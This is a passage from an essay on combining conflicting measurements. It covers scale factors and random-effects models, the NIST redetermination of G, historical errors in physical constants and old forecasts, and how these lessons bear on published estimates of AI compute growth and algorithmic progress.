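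That figure is probably a slip for 45%. Coverage of 0.45% would mean that the interval contained the truth only once in about 220 attempts, even after scaling had widened it. A rough calculation with the G data supports the higher figure. If each laboratory had a hidden error of 0.00056, the weighted mean would typically be wrong by 0.00023, whereas scaling gives an error of about 0.00014. A 95% interval would then contain the truth about three times in four. Coverage would be lower if the errors were more unequal, but it would be hard to get as low as 0.45%.

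Even at 45%, the simulation is a good argument for using random effects by default when nobody knows which model is right. The argument is that the intervals reflect the uncertainty more accurately, but the mean can still move in the wrong direction.

*Alternative to the application of PDG scale factors* (Erler and Ferro-Hernández, 2020) proposes a Bayesian version of the random-effects model for particle physics. The analyst sets a parameter α in advance to express how strongly they believe that the experiments have no hidden errors. When there are many results with similar errors, the method widens the error bar by the same factor as the Particle Data Group's formula. With few results it usually widens the error bar more, because a handful of experiments cannot rule out a large τ. D'Agostini found that scaling the kaon data in stages changed the answer. With the Bayesian method, the order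 of combining makes no difference if the analyst carries forward the joint probabilities of μ and τ instead of only an average and its error.

Erler and Ferro-Hernández tried their Bayesian method, which adds a hidden error, on the lifetime of the neutron. Some experiments count the decays in a beam of neutrons, while others trap very cold neutrons in a container called a bottle and later count how many are left. The beam experiments give longer lifetimes. Scaling gives an average of 879.71 ± 0.78 seconds, and the Bayesian method gives 880.5, with an error of about 0.9. The average rose by a full error bar because the hidden error shifted weight from the precise bottle experiments to a recent beam result with a larger stated error and a longer lifetime. They acknowledge this as a drawback, since an experiment that really did control its errors well gets too little weight.

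### The same instrument gives two answers

In April 2026 NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, announced the result of a ten-year attempt to repeat the BIPM measurement of the gravitational constant G. Stephan Schlamminger's team used the original instrument, which had moved from France to NIST in 2016. In this torsion balance, four small cylinders sit on a disk that hangs from a thin metal strip, and four larger cylinders stand around them on a carousel. The pull of the larger cylinders twists the strip, and the angle gives one value of G. In a second mode, electrodes hold the disk still, and the voltage needed to do so gives another value.

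Schlamminger feared that he might unconsciously steer the analysis towards the French value. So his colleague Patrick Abbott subtracted a secret number from the measured weights of some of the cylinders and put the number in an envelope. Until someone opened it, the team could find and correct mistakes without knowing whether each correction moved the result towards the French value or away from it. Schlamminger nearly opened the envelope in 2022 but stopped when he realised he had overlooked an effect of air pressure. He read out the number at a conference in July 2024.

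NIST's announcement gives G as 6.67387, which is 0.0235% lower than the French result. In NIST's record of the paper, the abstract of *Redetermination of the Gravitational Constant with the BIPM torsion balance at NIST* (Schlamminger, Chao and colleagues, 2026) gives 6.67366 ± 0.00020, which it puts at 0.0281% lower. On the abstract's numbers, the results of two experiments with the same instrument differ by about seven combined standard errors. At least one of the experiments has an error that its team did not list.

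Science News' *A new measurement reveals gravity is still hard to pin down* notes that the new value is closer than the French one to CODATA's recommended value. That is a reason to suspect the French result, as are the blinding and the newly found pressure effect. But CODATA's value is an average of experiments that disagree, and the NIST experiment also has problems.

NIST ran the balance with copper cylinders and again with sapphire ones, and describes the results as virtually identical in its announcement. Kumar looked at the four combinations of material and mode. With the electrodes on, copper gave 6.67364 and sapphire 6.67264, a difference of 0.015%. The four values scatter 2.9 times as much as expected from their stated errors. For the 15 older results, excluding BIPM's, the scatter is about three times what their stated errors would lead us to expect.

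If we multiply only the error of the historical mean by three, the chance of a gap as large as the one NIST found is about 2 in 10 million. If we also multiply NIST's own errors by three, the chance is 38%. So NIST's new result is unremarkable only if we assume that NIST understated its errors as badly as earlier researchers did. Anyone who uses a scale factor for past studies should be ready to apply it to the next study too.

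We cannot identify the wrong result by averaging, because the averaging formulas use only the values and their errors. The evidence about what went wrong is in the details of the experiments. Adding the NIST value to the 16 older results lowers the scaled mean by only about 0.00002. Leaving out the BIPM result lowers the Birge ratio only from 3.6 to 3.1, so no single result explains the disagreement.

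Kumar's comparison of the two modes is an example of such evidence. In all four matched tests, the freely twisting balance measured slightly more torque than the one held still, by about 1.9 piconewton-metres. The gravitational torque on the sapphire cylinders was less than half that on the copper ones, so if the instrument had misread every torque by the same percentage, the gap for sapphire would have been about half as large too. It wasn't. A constant offset fits much better than a constant percentage error, with a χ² of 1.1 against 12.1, where we expect 3. Nobody knows the cause yet, or which mode is at fault. Kumar suggests changing the distance between the cylinders, which would change the gravitational torque and show whether the offset stays the same.

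Analysts of AI trends could hide the result from themselves while they choose their method. A colleague could multiply each model's training compute by a secret factor that grows steadily with its release date. The analyst would then choose which models to exclude and which formula to fit without knowing the true growth rate, and subtract the secret trend at the end. This wouldn't fix errors in the method, but analysts couldn't stop looking for them just because the result matched a published rate.

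### What three results reveal about τ

*Titanic overconfidence* (Dixson, Pintar and colleagues, 2026) warns chip makers about the same problem. An industry roadmap sets a 2028 target for manufacturers to measure the width of lines on a chip to within 0.17 nanometres (at 95% confidence), and recommends combining different methods to reach it. Dixson and colleagues reanalysed three measurements of lines about 13 nanometres wide. Two kinds of electron microscope gave 12.9 ± 0.3 and 13.4 ± 0.2, and X-ray scattering gave 12.6 ± 0.3.

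The ordinary weighted mean has a 95% margin of about ±0.15 nanometres, which would meet the target. The random-effects model gives 13.0 ± 0.8 nanometres. Its estimate of the hidden error, τ, is 0.5 nanometres, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 1.3, so three results determine it only to within a factor of about six.

Without the 13.4, the other two results would have looked consistent, and nobody would have had a reason to add a hidden error. Dixson and colleagues therefore advise people with only a few results to assume the results are inconsistent unless there is independent evidence that they agree. They also found that passing a consistency test isn't enough. The three results passed with an added variance of (0.25)², which is only a quarter of the variance implied by a τ of 0.5.

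A formula that Costello and Watts give for a close relative of the DerSimonian-Laird estimate shows how slowly this improves. When N studies have equal stated errors, the standard error of the estimate of τ² is

(s² + τ²) × √(2/(N − 1))

With three studies, the standard error of the τ² estimate equals s² + τ², which is always larger than τ² itself. It falls to 82% of s² + τ² with four studies, 37% with 16, and 20% with 51.

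A τ estimate of zero is equally weak evidence. Most software sets τ to zero whenever χ² is below N − 1, which reduces the calculation to an ordinary weighted mean. Costello and Watts argue that this usually means the stated errors are too large, or the studies too few, to estimate τ at all. Even an accurate τ is only a lower bound on the hidden error, because τ, like S, misses any offset that all the studies share.

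### Choosing a model for AI trends

Scaling suits studies that all understate their errors by the same factor. Bootstrapped intervals for AI trends usually treat every model in a dataset as a separate observation, but developers release models in families. If the typical family has four near-copies, a dataset holds only a quarter as much information as its size suggests. Every interval would then be too narrow by a factor of two, whether the study covers 40 models or 400, and doubling all the stated errors would correct this.

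Adding a hidden error is better when estimates disagree because they use different methods, which is probably the more common case for algorithmic progress. In the Rosetta Stone analysis, for example, doubling the number of models would have narrowed each method's interval without making the methods agree. Adding the hidden error, τ, keeps a study with a very large dataset from dominating an average just because its bootstrap interval is narrow.

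However, the random-effects model shifts weight to the noisiest studies, whose errors may not be random in this literature. Small, noisy studies that draw a line through the cheapest models, as Scher did, tend to report rates that are too high. Adding a hidden error then moves the average towards those inflated rates. Analysts can check for this by calculating the mean with each method. If the two means differ by more than their error bars, the results of the precise and imprecise studies differ systematically, and the analyst should find out why before choosing either mean.

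Which interval to use also depends on whether the offsets are mistakes. For G they are, so the interval for μ is the right one. Studies of AI trends differ partly because they cover different years and tasks, so μ is an average over whichever studies happened to be published. A forecaster predicting the rate in a new setting needs the range where the next result is likely to fall, which requires adding τ² to the variance of the mean. For the three invented numbers, this raises the standard error from 2.1 to 3.6.

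Costello and Watts make a similar correction for the mass of the W boson, a particle that carries the weak nuclear force. In 2022 the CDF experiment reported a mass far above the theoretical prediction. When Costello and Watts allow for the usual scatter between experiments, the excess is no longer significant. They may well be right, but a large τ would also hide a real discovery, just as it could hide a real acceleration in AI progress behind the disagreements among older studies.

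With only three or four studies, a single fitted value of τ is unreliable. It is better to recalculate the average for several plausible values, as in the first table above, and see whether the forecast changes. If it does, the spread of estimates that different methods give on a single dataset is a better guide to τ than the scatter among three published rates.

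## How far did accepted values of physical constants later move?

Scaling the stated errors or adding a hidden error doesn't help when every result is wrong in the same direction, because the results then agree. The history of the physical constants shows how far off agreeing results have been, because later measurements are precise enough to treat as the true values when judging earlier ones.

### The speed of light

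In 1929 Raymond Birge set out to recommend one value for each of the main constants. He found three good measurements of the speed of light in a vacuum. Albert Michelson had used a rotating mirror and got 299,796 ± 4 km/s. Jean Mercier had measured electric waves on a pair of copper wires and got 299,700 ± 30 km/s. Edward Rosa and Noah Dorsey had compared the size of an electric charge in two systems of units. In theory that ratio equals the speed of light, and in 1907 they published a value of 299,710 ± 30 km/s.

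Birge raised Rosa and Dorsey's value to 299,790 km/s to correct for the older definition of the ohm they had used. He also replaced their ±30, which was a maximum error, with ±10. As Bokulich and Bocchi point out in *Kuhn's '5th Law of Thermodynamics'*, this made Mercier's value the outlier instead of Michelson's. Birge left out Mercier's result because he doubted the theory behind it. He then adopted Michelson's value unchanged, since including Rosa and Dorsey's would have moved the average by less than 1 km/s.

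Newer measurements of the speed of light in the 1930s came out lower. Some physicists thought that light might be slowing down, or that its speed rose and fell in a cycle. Birge considered this nonsense and reexamined the data in 1941. He found that Michelson had used the wrong refractive index to correct for the air along the light's path, and that Rosa and Dorsey's result contained a rounding error. He corrected both results and added six newer ones. The eight results came from six investigators using four methods, and they agreed. Their weighted mean was 299,776 ± 4 km/s, and Birge hoped that the value had "at last settled down".

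The accepted value of the speed of light jumped to about 299,792.4 km/s after the Second World War. Beauchemin and Staley (2026), in *Uncertainty*, give the laser measurement that ended the search in 1972 as 299,792.4574 ± 0.0011 km/s. In 1983 metrologists fixed the speed at exactly 299,792.458 km/s and have since defined the metre from it. Beauchemin and Staley also describe Marie Alfred Cornu's 1876 result. Cornu discussed possible errors over 75 pages and argued that each was small enough for a total precision of 0.1%, or ±300 km/s.

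Birge and Mercier stated *probable errors*, meaning that the true error has an even chance of being larger. A standard error is about 1.48 times the probable error, so the table counts misses by both measures.

| Result | Speed of light (km/s) | Distance from 299,792.458 | In stated errors | In standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cornu, 1876 | 300,400 ± 300 | +607.5 | 2.0 | – |
| Mercier, 1924 | 299,700 ± 30 | −92.5 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
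| Birge's choice, 1929 | 299,796 ± 4 | +3.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Birge's average, 1941 | 299,776 ± 4 | −16.5 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Laser, 1972 | 299,792.4574 ± 0.0011 | −0.0006 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last row is not a real test, because the fixed value was chosen to match that measurement. In 1941, Birge had more data than in 1929 and had corrected mistakes, yet his new value was nearly five times as far from the truth, with the same stated error. If that error had been right, a miss this large would happen by chance about once in 180 tries.

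### Planck's constant and its neighbours

The record of Planck's constant, which relates the energy of a quantum of light to its frequency, looks much the same. Grégis (2018), in *Assessing accuracy in measurement*, plots every recommended value since 1941. The values converge and their error bars shrink, but on several occasions the error bars of successive values don't overlap, as between 1950 and 1952. An enlarged view of the later part of the plot shows the same pattern, with smaller jumps and smaller error bars.

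Birge's own 1929 value for the Planck constant was 1.2% too low, about ten times its stated error. The value recommended in 2014 was (6.626070040 ± 0.000000081) × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. In 2019 metrologists fixed the constant at 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴, which was 17 parts per billion, or 1.4 standard errors, above the 2014 value. Estimates became far more accurate between 1929 and 2014, but a reader who took the error bars literally would have been misled several times.

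Bokulich and Bocchi show how 27 constants changed between the 2014 and 2018 sets of recommended values. Many of the new values differ from the old ones by more than the old standard error. If the two sets were independent, about a third would be expected to, but the 2018 set reuses much of the 2014 data, so the expected share is lower. The 27 cases aren't independent of each other either, because equations link the constants and one bad input can shift many of them together. Barry Taylor, who worked on the recommended values for decades, once suggested printing a warning about this in large red letters above every table.

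### The surprise index

In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, Henrion and Fischhoff (2002, first published 1986) measured such jumps with a *surprise index*, the share of new results that lie more than 2.3 old standard errors from the old result. If the standard errors are correct and the errors are normally distributed, the index should be about 2%. They examined historical measurements and recommended values of the constants and concluded that the reported errors were consistently too small.

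One of their examples is the charge of the electron, which Robert Millikan measured in 1912 from the motion of charged oil drops. Fifteen years later, his value turned out to be off by 0.6%, or three standard errors. Another is a parameter from particle physics that measures how far certain decays violate a symmetry between matter and antimatter. Six measurements from before 1973 agreed reasonably well. Later, more accurate measurements differed from the mean of those six by about seven standard errors, and nobody had found the reason in the experiments themselves.

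Henrion and Fischhoff blame overconfidence. In psychological experiments, experts and lay people usually give ranges that are too narrow. When asked for a range with a 98% chance of containing the answer, they typically miss it 20% to 45% of the time. Physicists rely partly on the same kind of judgement when they estimate a systematic error, because repeated readings of one instrument don't reveal that error.

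The index attributes every jump to an error in the older value. Birge's 1941 figure lies 3.4 standard errors from his 1929 figure, so the 1929 figure counts as a surprise, although it was the better of the two. The index can also stay low when results share an error, as it would have for the speed of light between 1935 and 1941, when results agreed with one another but were all too low. More generally, Grégis points out that a low index is consistent with the absence of hidden errors but cannot prove it.

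### Forty-one thousand measurements

Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, examined the same question on a far larger scale, with 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities, each measured at least five times. The measurements come from reviews of medical trials, tables of nuclear and particle data, and comparisons in which many laboratories measure the same sample. Bailey divided the difference between every pair of measurements of a quantity by their combined standard error. A separate set covers 320 measurements of seven constants, including the speed of light, Planck's constant and the gravitational constant.

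The table gives the share of pairs that differ by more than 2, 3 and 5 combined standard errors, and the distance within which 95% of pairs fall.

| Data | Over 2 | Over 3 | Over 5 | 95% lie within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory comparisons | 35% | 23% | 12% | 9.0 |
| Physical constants | 22% | 14% | 7.8% | 7.2 |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 8.2% | 3.3% | 4.0 |
| Particle physics | 16% | 7.5% | 2.4% | 3.7 |
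| Medicine | 18% | 7.4% | 2.0% | 3.5 |
| Bell curve | 4.6% | 0.27% | 0.00006% | 2.0 |

For physical constants, the share of pairs more than 2.3 standard errors apart must be between 14% and 22%, so an index like Henrion and Fischhoff's would be roughly ten times its ideal value. The gravitational constant accounts for part of the excess, and the other six constants look much like the medical data.

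The shape of the distribution matters more than the rates. Bailey fitted the differences with a Student's t curve, whose tails fall off as a power of distance. For most of the data, the power is between about 1.6 and 3.3. At a power of 2, doubling the distance cuts the chance of a disagreement at least that large to a quarter. On a bell curve, going from 2.5 to 5 standard errors cuts it by a factor of more than 20,000. Between 2% and 12% of pairs differ by at least five standard errors, so an analyst who sees such a gap has little reason to treat it as practically impossible.

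Counting pairs exaggerates the number of bad measurements. If one result in ten is far off, it affects nine of the 45 pairs, or 20%. But Bailey also inferred the distribution of individual results from the pairs by simulation, and its tails were slightly heavier than those of the pairs.

If every laboratory understated its errors by the same factor, the differences would follow a wider bell curve, and one scale factor would correct all the error bars. The heavy tails mean that the factor varies widely, with most results fairly well described by their error bars and a few badly wrong. The other correction, which adds a single hidden error of fixed size, doesn't describe that pattern either.

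### Errors that nobody noticed

The statistician W. J. Youden thought the cause was plain. A laboratory often calculates its error from repeated observations under carefully controlled conditions, which repeat the same mistake every time. According to his *Systematic errors in physical constants*, the gap between two laboratories' values is almost always a large multiple of the error that either one stated. He thought the calculated errors were unrelated to the real ones.

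In many cases physicists later found the mistake. Millikan had used a wrong value for the viscosity of air. A German team's 1996 value for the gravitational constant was 50 standard errors from the accepted one, and tracing the cause to an assumption about one electrical component took eight years. The recommended fine-structure constant moved by 6.5 standard errors between 2006 and 2010 because theorists had miscalculated some terms. At NIST, a ring that held samples in position had slowly slipped over 35 years and spoiled several measured half-lives. Bailey, who collected the last three examples, also lists a discordant NIST value for Planck's constant that an entirely new team failed to explain. Later measurements by the same group were normal.

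These cases are known because somebody found the error, so they can't show how common hidden errors are. Bailey makes a stronger case by ruling out other explanations for large disagreements. Old, careless work isn't the cause, because the laboratory comparisons have the heaviest tails and 93% of those data were less than 16 years old. Selective publication can't explain the disagreements alone either, because if errors were normally distributed and correctly estimated, journals would have to reject millions of studies for each disagreement of five standard errors they published.

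Bailey proposes a model of how the tails arise. Researchers look for hidden errors by changing conditions and checking whether the result changes. Large errors usually show up, and researchers fix them or add them to the error bar, but the checks miss some. If a hidden error can be of almost any size, with large ones rarer in a regular way, the remaining errors follow a t curve whose power depends on the number of truly independent checks. Under the simplest version of this assumption, a power of 2 or 3 corresponds to two or three such checks. The number may be that low because checks within one laboratory share people, equipment and theory. The model fits the data, but Bailey chose it after seeing them and had no separate count of checks to compare it with.

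### Stopping at the accepted value

The physicist Ernest Lawrence gave Birge a less flattering explanation for the agreement of 1941. In his account, a new precision experiment at first gives results far from the accepted value. The investigator finds and removes sources of error until the result comes close to that value, and "then he stops!" Any errors that remain happen to bring the result close to the accepted value, and the next investigator has one more result to match. Physicists call this the *bandwagon effect*.

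The speed of light is the standard example, and its measurements clustered around a wrong value twice. Birge noticed in 1941 that five measurements from before 1907 also agreed with one another. Their weighted mean was 299,873 km/s, nearly 100 km/s above the newer group's and 80 km/s above today's value. We would expect two groups that agree internally but not with each other if experimenters steer towards their contemporaries' results, or if each generation shares a flawed technique.

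As a remedy, Birge suggested measuring the same quantity by several different methods. But the eight results of 1941 already came from four methods, and as a group they were still too low. That makes a shared technical flaw less likely to be the whole explanation, and Lawrence's explanation more plausible.

In Bailey's data, two physics measurements published at about the same time are more likely to agree than two published further apart, while in medicine the time between publications makes no difference. Bailey interprets the physics pattern as bias from either expectations or common methods, but publication dates alone can't distinguish the two.

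Participants in the laboratory comparisons don't know the expected answer or each other's results, so they can't stop when they reach an expected value. They disagree more than any other group in Bailey's table. Some of this is sloppiness, since one laboratory reported a radioactivity of 139,352 ± 0.82 for a water sample whose true value was about 31. Still, heavy tails can clearly arise without laboratories following each other's results. If anything, expectations hide them, and Bailey thinks that physics data would look worse without such bias. Hiding the result from the analysts, as Schlamminger's team did for the gravitational constant, can therefore make a field's disagreements larger while making its errors less biased by expectations.

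Close cooperation can produce lighter tails. When Bailey looked only at six leading national laboratories comparing standards such as mass and length, the power rose to about 10, which is close to a bell curve. These laboratories share methods and regularly compare results. On chemical analyses, the same six did no better than other laboratories. Bailey also warns that consistency is easier to achieve than accuracy, because a bias in a shared method may go unnoticed until someone invents a new method.

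### Leaving out the results that don't fit

Committees add their own error when they drop inputs that disagree, because the remaining inputs agree closely and the stated error of the average shrinks. Taylor and two colleagues admitted in their 1969 adjustment of the constants that their inputs were a "highly expurgated group" and that the resulting confidence "is not justified".

We can check one such decision against today's values. *Pilgrims' Progress in Search of the Fundamental Constants*, by the Caltech physicist Jesse DuMond, describes the adjustment that he and Richard Cohen completed in 1963. They had two sets of x-ray data that were each internally consistent but contradicted each other. They found no reason to prefer either and discarded both. That left two values of the fine-structure constant, 0.00729720 and 0.00729739, which differ by 26 parts per million, and no other data to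 decide between them. They rejected the higher value because it needed an uncertain theoretical correction for the structure of the proton.

Their reason was good, but the choice was wrong. Today's value is about 0.00729735, which is 21 parts per million above the value they kept and 5 below the one they rejected. The choice also affected other constants, because it shifted the electron's charge by 78 parts per million, three times the gap between the two values. The charge they recommended was about 47 parts per million too low, while DuMond put the adjustment's errors at 10 or 20. By 1965, a younger physicist's new measurement pointed to the higher value, and DuMond called the question an unsolved problem that he had to leave to his successors.

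Selection didn't cause the 1941 error, since Birge averaged all eight results that he thought relevant. Each explanation therefore covers only some of the cases.

### Choose one result or cover them all?

In 1970 physicists at a conference in Gaithersburg, Maryland, debated whether to abolish adjustments of the constants. Peter Bender, an astrophysicist, didn't want to go that far, but he objected to the way committees treated conflicting results. When two results disagree, the first may be wrong, the second may be wrong, or both teams may have understated their errors. Committees made a yes-or-no decision and then published an uncertainty that didn't account for the chance that they had decided wrongly. Bender proposed that evaluators give each possibility a probability and average the outcomes with those weights. He argued that most users want the best current estimate of the true value,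 with a realistic uncertainty.

Taylor disagreed about the purpose of an adjustment. He called the recommended values its least important result, because most people who look up a constant don't need its last digits and those who do will read the original papers. He thought the benefit came from critically reviewing the experiments, which uncovers mistakes and tests whether the theories of physics are consistent with each other. He considered enlarging the errors until all the data agree "an admission of defeat", because it treats all the data as bad and throws away information. Cohen and DuMond had made a related argument in 1965, that inflating an error for safety protects the researcher from contradiction but may hide a discrepancy that would have revealed something new.

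Each side can cite a case that supports it. For the speed of light in 1929, Birge's selection gave 299,796 ± 4 km/s, a range that includes the true value. Grégis sketches a cautious alternative, with an error bar wide enough to cover all three results. That range, 299,670 to 299,800, would also include the true value, but its centre is 57 km/s too low. A weighted mean that includes Mercier's result, with the Particle Data Group's scale factor applied, gives 299,793.7 ± 5.6, which is as good as Birge's choice. Mercier's stated error was so large that including his result hardly changed the mean.

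Bender's approach would have worked better in 1963. An evaluator who thought the two values of the fine-structure constant equally likely would have published their midpoint with a stated uncertainty of about 13 parts per million, and the true value was 8 parts per million from that midpoint. Unlike in 1929, both candidates had small stated uncertainties and the case for either was weak, so a wrong choice was both likely and serious.

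Taylor's argument also depends on someone doing a better experiment soon, which is a fair assumption in physics. According to Bailey, a new measurement of a constant typically has an error 1.8 times smaller than the best earlier one, so a bad value doesn't last. Because precision in medicine depends on recruiting more patients, a new medical study typically has an error about 1.6 times larger than the best earlier one, and a wrong value can last much longer.

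Grégis largely sides with Taylor for research, where narrow error bars make anomalies visible and no urgent decision depends on the last decimal. But someone deciding today whether water is safe to drink, or whether an aircraft wing will hold, can't wait for researchers to find their mistakes. Grégis adds that even a cautious error bar gives no guarantee, because it expresses what an experimenter should believe if no unnoticed error remains. In 2011 the OPERA experiment reported neutrinos travelling faster than light with a very small stated error, and many physicists, including members of the team, didn't believe it. They were right, and a year later the team had found the faults in its measurement.

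CODATA now does some of what Taylor called defeat, since it expands the stated errors of conflicting inputs so that it can keep them. But it publishes the expansion factors, so readers can still see where the inputs disagree.

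## Does the record of constants carry over to quantities that change?

The speed of light was the same in 1929 as in 1941, so if its accepted value changed between those years, at least one of the values was wrong. The rate of AI progress, however, can change between two studies. When a study from 2025 finds faster progress than one from 2020, the older study may have been wrong, or progress may have sped up. The record of constants is evidence only about how often researchers are wrong. Old forecasts of population and energy use are a closer match for estimates of AI progress, because their errors come from real change as well as mistakes.

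### Scoring old forecasts like old measurements

Shlyakhter and Kammen (1992), in *Estimating the Range of Uncertainty in Future Development*, scored measurements and forecasts the same way. For an old value A with a stated standard error Δ, they took a later and much better value a, and calculated

x = (a − A) / Δ

For particle physics they used a 1973 survey by A. P. Bukhvostov of the Leningrad Nuclear Physics Institute, which compared the 1964 and 1972 values of 181 properties of elementary particles. If the 1964 error estimates had been right, about one value in 1.7 million would have been off by more than five times its stated error. The share of values off by more than x times their stated error actually fell roughly as e^(−x), which implies that about one value in 150 was off by more than five times its stated error.

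Shlyakhter and Kammen, following Bukhvostov, explain this by uncertainty in the errors themselves. Suppose the real error is t times the stated one, and t varies between estimates. Their follow-up, *Uncertainties in Modeling Low Probability/High Consequence Events*, assumes that the probability of t falls off from t = 1 like the right half of a bell curve of width u. A large miss, x times the stated error, can then come from a slightly understated error and very bad luck, or from a badly understated error and ordinary luck. The chance of each combination goes as exp(−x²/2t² − t²/2u²), which is largest when t² = ux. Substituting that value gives exp(−x/u), an exponential tail with one parameter.

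If u is zero, every stated error is correct and the distribution is a bell curve. If u is at least 1 and x is at least 3, the chance of missing by more than x is approximately exp(−x/(0.7u + 0.6)).

| u | Where it fits | A 95% interval must widen by | Chance of a miss beyond 5 stated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Errors stated correctly | 1 | 0.00006% |
| 1 | Physical constants | 1.9 | 2% |
| 2 | – | 3.0 | 8% |
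| 3 | Population and US energy forecasts | 4.1 | 15% |
| 4 | – | 5.2 | 22% |

The tail is still lighter than the one Bailey later found in 41,000 measurements. With u = 1, a miss of ten errors is nearly 50 times less likely than a miss of five, whereas under Bailey's power of 2 it is only four times less likely.

### Population and energy

In 1972 the United Nations published low, medium and high projections of the 1985 population of 164 countries. Shlyakhter and Kammen assumed that the true value had a 68% chance of falling between low and high, so they used half the range as the standard error. For the 133 countries they kept, u was about 3. It was about the same for the 37 industrialised countries, where the data are better.

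They applied the correction to France, whose 2005 population the UN had projected at 58.0 to 59.7 million. Treating that range as a 95% interval and widening it by a factor of 4.1 gives 55.2 to 62.1 million. The actual population, excluding overseas territories, was about 61 million, which is outside the UN's range but inside the wider one.

The value of u depends heavily on what the UN meant by "low" and "high", and treating that range as a 68% interval is a guess. If Shlyakhter and Kammen had taken the old ranges as 95% intervals, every x would have doubled and u would have been larger still. They also dropped 31 countries, almost a fifth of the total, because the errors there were up to 300 times the stated error. Some of those errors came from bad censuses or political manipulation, which is a fair reason to leave them out. Others came from waves of war refugees, and a forecaster in 1972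 couldn't have known which countries to exclude.

The 1992 paper finds u near 1 for forecasts of US energy demand, but the follow-up gives about 3 for forecasts of the US energy sector. Two features of the 1992 paper's method probably lowered its estimate of u. It took its standard errors from the scatter among at least 11 forecasters at a time, which is usually wider than the range any one of them would state. It also used the average of eight newer forecasts as the "true" value, because the year being forecast, 2000, hadn't arrived.

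*Quantifying the credibility of energy projections from trends in past data* (Shlyakhter, Kammen and colleagues, 1994) extended the exercise to projections for more than 170 energy-producing and energy-using sectors of the US economy. The bell curve again made extreme outcomes look much too rare. Triangular distributions did worse because they give no chance to anything outside their range. Many modellers like them because they need only a low, a middle and a high value.

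Even a good record of past errors can become a poor guide to future ones. The US Energy Information Administration has published long-range projections of quantities such as coal use and the price of oil since 1982. For 15 of 17 such quantities, the largest 5% of errors occurred more often in 2005–2014 than in the decade before. For ten of them, every extreme overestimate in the 30-year record fell in that last decade, when fracking transformed oil and gas and a recession cut demand. An analyst who had set error bars in 2004 from two decades of carefully scored forecasts would have made them too narrow.

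When a quantity has no record, forecasters have to borrow a value of u from other quantities. For sea-level rise, Shlyakhter and Kammen used u = 1, the value that fits physical constants, which raised the estimated chance of a rise above one metre by 2050 from 0.5% to 5%. AI forecasters are in a similar position because they have only a handful of published rates to score.

### Compute growth since 2018

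In 2018, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing more than 11× a year. It now grows 5× a year, doubling every 5.2 months.

OpenAI gave no interval for the rate, but it aimed to get each model's compute right to within a factor of two or three. Compute rose 300,000-fold from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, to AlphaGo Zero. At worst, if the estimates for these two models were off by a factor of three in opposite directions, the doubling time would lie between 2.9 and 4.1 months. So errors in the compute estimates can't account for the gap.

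AlphaGo Zero's unusually high compute use only partly explains the estimate of rapid growth. By OpenAI's own figures, Google's 2016 translation system used about 14,000 times as much compute as AlexNet did four years earlier, which also works out to a doubling every 3.5 months. Growth was that fast because it started from a very low base. Until 2014 most developers trained on one to eight chips, and two years later the large runs used up to 100. Repeating that increase from a larger base is expensive, and growth slowed as training costs rose.

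The growth rate had already changed once. OpenAI found that training compute doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012, and every 3.4 months after that. Forecasters could not have predicted this sevenfold speed-up from the previous half-century of steady growth. A forecaster who assumed that the 3.4-month doubling would continue would have expected the largest training run to use about 2.5 × 10³¹ FLOP by July 2025. Grok 4, the largest known run at the time, used 50,000 times less.

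Today's estimate has a 90% interval of 4× to 6× a year. Converting it to a 95% interval and widening it by a factor of 1.9, which suits physical constants, would give about 3× to 8×. Widening it by a factor of 4.1 instead would give about 2× to 13×, just wide enough to include the 2018 rate.

### Algorithmic progress since 2020

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, made the first well-known estimate of algorithmic progress. They retrained a series of image classifiers and counted the operations each one needed to match AlexNet. That number fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months.

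They gave no interval for this rate either, although they acknowledged that it was uncertain. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and stopping there would have made the gain 30× instead of 44×. Rates for other tasks were quite different. The compute needed for a given quality of translation halved every six months, and the compute needed for a given level of play in the video game Dota halved every 25 days, though the Dota figure covers only two months of one team's work. They thought a halving time of 16 months was probably too long, because the method starts from the first model to reach a capability and misses all the progress that made the capability possible.

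Two years later, Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a formula to many vision models in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) and estimated nine months. Their 95% interval, 3.6 to 25 months, includes the earlier estimate of 16 months. Their method could also pick up gains from better software libraries for the chips, which a count of operations leaves out.

The table converts all of these to yearly factors and compares each interval with the next estimate.

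| Estimate | Rate per year | Interval | Next estimate | Inside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute: OpenAI, 2018 | 11× | 7.6× to 18× (worst case above) | 5× today | No |
| Algorithms: Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | 1.7× | None | 2.5× | – |
| Algorithms: Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022 | 2.5× | 95%: 1.4× to 10× | 2.7× | Yes |
| Algorithms: Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.7× | 95%: 1.8× to 6.3× | 6× | Barely |
| Algorithms: Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 1× to 50× | 16× | Yes |
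| Algorithms: Scher, 2025 | 20× | 80%: 2× to 200× | 10× | Yes |

This looks better than the physicists' record, but mostly because the intervals are so wide. Later estimates would rarely fall outside an interval from 1× to 50×. The one fairly tight interval for algorithms, from 2024, has done worse. On a log scale, later estimates of 6×, 10× and 16× lie 1.8, 3.0 and 4.1 standard errors above its central estimate. Widening the interval by the factor for constants gives 1.2× to 14×, which includes 10× but not 16×. The factor for population forecasts gives 0.5× to 90×. That includes all three later estimates, but also values below 1×, which would mean algorithms are getting worse.

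The estimated rates of algorithmic progress rise at almost every step, but the sequence alone can't settle whether progress sped up, because most steps also changed the method, the task or both. The first two estimates cover the same field over mostly the same years, so the drop from 16 months to nine must come from how progress was measured. Translation already had a six-month halving time before 2018. When Ho reran the 2024 method on newer data, the central estimate stayed at 3×. The jump to 10× and beyond coincided with the use of benchmark scores and the inclusion of post-training.

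Multiplying the 2018 and 2020 rates together would have given a forecast of 19× a year for effective compute. Today's figures give 15× to 50×. The forecast of compute was far too high and the forecast of algorithms was too low, but the two errors partly cancelled, I think by luck.

### One ruler for both periods

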